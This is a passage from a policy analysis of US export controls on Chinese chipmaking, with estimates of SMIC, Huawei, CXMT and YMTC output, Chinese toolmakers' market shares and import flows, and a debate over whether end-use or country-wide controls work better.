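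Approvals for chipmakers have been taking months. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*, citing Bloomberg, reports that BIS has lost 101 employees, or 19 percent, and that Kessler insists on personally examining nearly every application. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the committee's senior Democrat asked BIS about reports that it had stopped issuing licences on time.

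The US-China Business Council, a trade association, surveyed its members in August 2026. Among companies with delayed applications, 82 percent said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order (Khalid (2026), in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*). The figure is weak evidence about section 744.23 in particular, because these companies want faster licences and the survey was not limited to chips. But a supplier can lose a sale through a long delay just as it can through a refusal, and a delay gives it no decision to appeal against.

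BIS does not publish how many applications it receives under section 744.23, how many it approves or refuses, or how long they take. It also has not published the annual licences for foreign-owned plants or their quantity limits. US law normally keeps licensing information confidential, but congressional committees can request it and sometimes release it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies*, for example, put approvals for listed Chinese companies at more than $23 billion. That figure is the value of what BIS licensed, and companies may ship far less.

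Even Congress can wait a long time for the data. In January 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained in its *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023) that BIS had sent one small batch of documents six months after a November 2020 request, and nothing since.

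## What the controls have done to Chinese chip and equipment production

Few licensing figures are available, so most evidence about the controls comes from what Chinese companies make and buy. They make more advanced chips than they did in October 2022, and Chinese toolmakers have grown very quickly. But China's output of AI processors is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and no Chinese company sells an advanced lithography machine. It is much harder to tell how much of this is due to section 744.23.

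### Logic chips at SMIC and Huawei

SMIC's best process in mass production is N+3, which TechInsights found in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes it as an improved 7-nanometre process that still falls well short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC has made 5-nanometre chips in volume since 2020. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Kirin 9030 is also much less efficient than its foreign rivals.

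Teardowns don't show how many chips SMIC can make, and estimates differ more than twofold. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and called this conservative. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, put the whole country's output of such wafers at fewer than 20,000 a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years.

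The difference may be partly because a plant still tuning its machines produces less than its full capacity. However, the bank UBS estimates that China can process only 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at 28 nanometres and below, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*. That makes 45,000 at 7 nanometres alone seem unlikely.

Output also depends on yield, the share of dies (individual chips) on a wafer that work, which SMIC keeps secret. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, and about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer. At a yield of 20 percent, 1,000 wafers would supply enough dies for 8,000 910Cs, and at 50 percent, enough for 20,000. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies from a wafer than TSMC does. It also cites a JP Morgan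 estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from bare wafer to packaged chip, against about three months for a similar chip at TSMC.

The US government put Huawei's 2025 production of Ascend chips at no more than 200,000, while SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both put it at about 800,000. The estimates differ partly because the government's figure covers chips that Huawei makes domestically, while the higher ones include chips built around some of the 2.9 million dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC in violation of US controls. Even so, Patel and colleagues thought the government's figure was far too low.

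For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips, which it divides by where Huawei gets the memory:

| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Together these chips have about the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million, so Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of the estimates. Epoch AI inferred the smuggling figures, which are the weakest part of the estimates, from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and calls them highly speculative.

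SMIC is nevertheless doing well financially. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, over 90 percent of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). The controls are part of the reason, because Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips need domestic ones. Chip designers are queuing for SMIC's limited advanced lines (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). With this much demand, SMIC can earn record profits even if its yields are poor.

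### Memory at CXMT and YMTC

Chinese companies are closer to the leaders in ordinary memory. CXMT had 10 percent of the world DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier (China Daily, *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share*, 2026). In the same quarter, YMTC shipped 16.5 percent of the world's flash memory, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix (Kwon, *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*, 2026). YMTC ranked only fifth by revenue because it sells fewer of the expensive products that businesses buy.

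YMTC's rise is the best evidence that a Chinese chipmaker can grow without normal American support. Although the company is on the Entity List and section 744.23 covers its advanced plants, its share of world flash-memory revenue rose from 9 to 14 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. One reason is that YMTC makes memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then bonds them together, which Kwon reports has helped it add layers with its existing equipment. A worldwide memory shortage has also helped by leaving buyers with less choice. Market share includes older products, so it does not show how many advanced chips YMTC makes.

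HBM has been much harder for Chinese companies to make. In October 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess 2026) reported that CXMT planned to start making HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200, although its yields had reached only 20 to 30 percent. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

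Those yields may have causes other than the controls. Samsung could buy any equipment it wanted, yet it also had trouble getting its HBM into Western AI chips. The HBM shortage may also ease. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects that by then the weaker performance of Huawei's processors will hold the company back more than the HBM shortage.

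### Chinese toolmakers

Naura, which makes etching and deposition machines, rose from eighth place among the world's toolmakers in 2022 to fifth in 2025, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). From 2020 to 2025 the revenue of AMEC, another maker of etching machines, grew more than fivefold, as Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports. But growth has been very uneven across types of machine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated Chinese companies' shares of world sales:

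| Type of machine | Chinese share in 2024 | Change since 2019 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry stripping (removing used photoresist) | 35% | +17 |
| Dry etching | 11% | +9 |
| Physical vapour deposition | 10% | +9 |
| Chemical vapour deposition | 7% | +6 |
| Atomic layer deposition | Under 1% | No gain |
| Older (i-line) lithography | 4% | Little or none |

Chinese companies have their largest share in a small market worth about $300 million a year. They have almost none of the market for atomic layer deposition equipment, which matters most for advanced chips. These figures are based on self-reported revenue, so they measure sales, not how well the machines work at 7 nanometres. They also exclude machines that a group builds only for its own use.

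That omission could matter for Huawei-backed SiCarrier. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025) cites a report that a SiCarrier subsidiary had built a prototype deep-ultraviolet lithography machine, which SMIC was testing. SiCarrier had also raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of one subsidiary. But the committee found no Chinese company had yet produced a commercially viable machine of this kind. Epoch AI does not expect China to make advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

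Chinese toolmakers' share of their domestic market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, according to the House committee. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* reports that the share has since passed 30 percent, though the two sources may measure it differently. YMTC wants Chinese suppliers to provide as much as 70 percent of the equipment for its fourth plant (Wang, 2026, *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*). But Li (2026) notes in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that advanced flash memory still depends on foreign machines. A plant that lacks even one essential foreign machine can't run, even if most of its equipment is Chinese.

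### What China imports, and from where

China imported $47.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to customs data in TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). The table combines TrendForce's figures for Japan with Nikkei Asia's for the other countries. Nikkei Asia gives the 2025 amounts and the changes from 2024, which together give the 2024 amounts.

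| Shipped from | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $14.3 billion | $6.4 billion in the first half |
| Singapore | About $4.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Malaysia | Under $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| United States | About $3 billion | About $2 billion |

The Netherlands is the other main source, with about $35 billion from 2020 to 2025, compared with more than $42 billion from Japan.

These records show where a shipment came from but don't identify the machine's maker. Imports from the United States fell by a third in 2025, but Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together had revenue of nearly $19 billion from China that fiscal year. Much of their equipment now comes from factories in Singapore and Malaysia, and their revenue also includes servicing.

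The industry association SEMI instead counts what toolmakers bill to customers in each region. Its total for 2025 was $135 billion, and subtracting the other regions leaves about $49 billion for China. This figure is a useful measure of the market's size, but it includes sales to foreign-owned plants there, such as Samsung's.

Imports also rise when Chinese companies expect new rules. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's three most advanced immersion lithography models. Chinese orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled in 2024, and China bought 70 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold that year, up from 26 percent in 2022.

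BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in the weeks between, more than half of the 13 million that China obtained in total. They also report that Japan and the Netherlands often follow new US equipment rules about six months later, if at all, which leaves time for rush orders.

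Monthly data are too erratic to prove stockpiling. The *China Semicap Imports Tracker* (2025) recorded $7.1 billion of chipmaking equipment imports in September 2025, 68 percent more than in August. Chinese buyers may have been stockpiling because they expected new restrictions, or a few large deliveries may have arrived in the same month.

### Whom the foreign toolmakers supplied

The House committee got sales data from the five largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. Their combined revenue from China was $38 billion in fiscal 2024, up 66 percent from 2022 and equal to 39 percent of their worldwide revenue. State-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of the revenue from China.

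The committee then looked at sales to Chinese companies that were already on a US restricted list at the time:

| Seller | Sales to restricted companies, 2024 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The three American toolmakers | $786 million | Down 56% |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion | More than tripled for the two combined |
| ASML | $2.98 billion | |

US restrictions clearly held back American companies. It is less clear how much business those companies lost to Tokyo Electron and ASML. Tokyo Electron competes with them directly, but most of ASML's sales are lithography machines, which no American company makes.

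The committee also found that restrictions on one company can shift sales to another. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million. But its sales to all the companies that were on a list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Many of these companies were listed only after they had bought the machines. The committee suggested that new Chinese companies had taken over the work of the listed ones. It did not accuse Lam or any other toolmaker of breaking the law.

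These figures identify the customers well, but they are weak evidence about section 744.23 because its licence requirements depend on what each building makes. Two of the committee's three lists don't restrict exports. Sales to a company on the third, the Entity List, may have been licensed sales to an older plant. For example, one toolmaker requested 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and BIS approved 110 and refused 22.

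### Why it is hard to say which rule did what

The end-use rules began in October 2022, together with new controls on listed machines and on Americans' work. BIS put YMTC on the Entity List two months later, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023. At least two of these rules restrict the sale of a pump part from California to YMTC.

CXMT comes closest to a separate test of section 744.23, because BIS had still not put it on the Entity List when the House committee reported in October 2025. Section 744.23 was therefore the main US barrier to CXMT buying ordinary American supplies for advanced plants. CXMT kept growing, but Patel and colleagues report that it had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be listed, and BIS changed the definition of advanced DRAM twice that winter. CXMT may therefore have kept growing only because the rule had not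 yet had time to work.

Stockpiles delay the effect on Huawei too. Epoch AI expects the company to use up its old stock of foreign HBM in 2026, so its 2027 output should be a better measure of the HBM controls' effect than its output so far. Plants can also run for a while on stored seals and pump parts. Nikkei Asia quotes an anonymous industry executive as saying that Chinese plants take consumable parts from one machine to repair others. This is a single account, but the any-item rule should produce this kind of shortage.

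### Have the controls slowed China at a tolerable cost?

The best evidence that the controls have limited Chinese production comes from AI chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, while advanced plants could make processor dies for more than 5 million. Epoch AI later made a similar estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, but it isn't independent confirmation because it relies partly on figures from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm.

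The cost to American toolmakers also looks bearable so far, since all three still made more than 30 percent of their fiscal 2025 sales in China. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that chipmakers would build the same plants elsewhere if China were shut out.

Critics can reply that Huawei has adapted. Patel and colleagues thought it could not make 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, but Epoch AI now expects it to make 1.5 million. Half of those use slower memory, which makes them suitable for a narrower range of AI work. The controls therefore seem to have reduced the quality of Huawei's chips more than their number.

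The more serious problem is that most of this evidence concerns controls on particular products rather than end uses. BIS restricts HBM based on its technical specifications, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. There is a strong case that all the controls together have slowed Chinese AI chip production. Section 744.23 probably contributed by withholding parts and service, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

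### Do they help Chinese toolmakers?

CSET thinks the controls have almost certainly increased demand for Chinese equipment, because chipmakers that fear losing foreign suppliers have a reason to develop machines with local ones. The any-item rule strengthens that reason, since a plant that moves to more advanced chips loses American seals and service as well as new machines. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that without allied controls the result could be "lose-lose", because European and Japanese companies can supply many of the missing parts. American companies would then have less money for research, while their Chinese competitors would have more.

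Supporters of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign equipment long before 2022. A 2015 government roadmap set a target of Chinese immersion lithography machines by 2025, and the state's main chip fund has raised about $100 billion over three rounds. The House committee argues that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much money as they can use. But new toolmakers also need customers willing to test unproven machines, and the controls have given them more such customers.

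The figures show less clear evidence of the predicted damage to American companies. From 2019 to 2024, China's gain in market share for deposition equipment roughly matched Japan's loss, while the American share stayed near 61 percent. But American companies lost 4 percentage points of market share in dry etching and 7 in polishing machines. They might have sold more without the controls, but their Chinese revenue has not collapsed, so any cut in their research is more a future risk than a current effect.

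### Would country-wide controls work better?

McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told Congress that the controls were working, but not well enough. The House committee agrees, and its best example is the NXT:1980i. Chinese companies bought many of these machines, supposedly to make older chips, but they can also make 7-nanometre chips. A country-wide ban would apply regardless of what buyers say they will make.

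The committee would extend such a ban to every machine that can process 300-millimetre wafers. That would push even plants that make chips for cars or appliances towards Chinese toolmakers. If the United States acted alone, much of the business would first go to toolmakers in allied countries. In 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron sold more than five times as much to restricted companies as the three American toolmakers did. McGuire proposes ending the allies' exemptions from US rules until their own rules match.

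CSET's market-share figures suggest that a joint ban should cover only a few types of machine. In dry stripping, Chinese firms already have a third of the world market, so a ban would mostly give them the rest of their home market. In lithography and atomic layer deposition, Chinese plants have almost no local suppliers.
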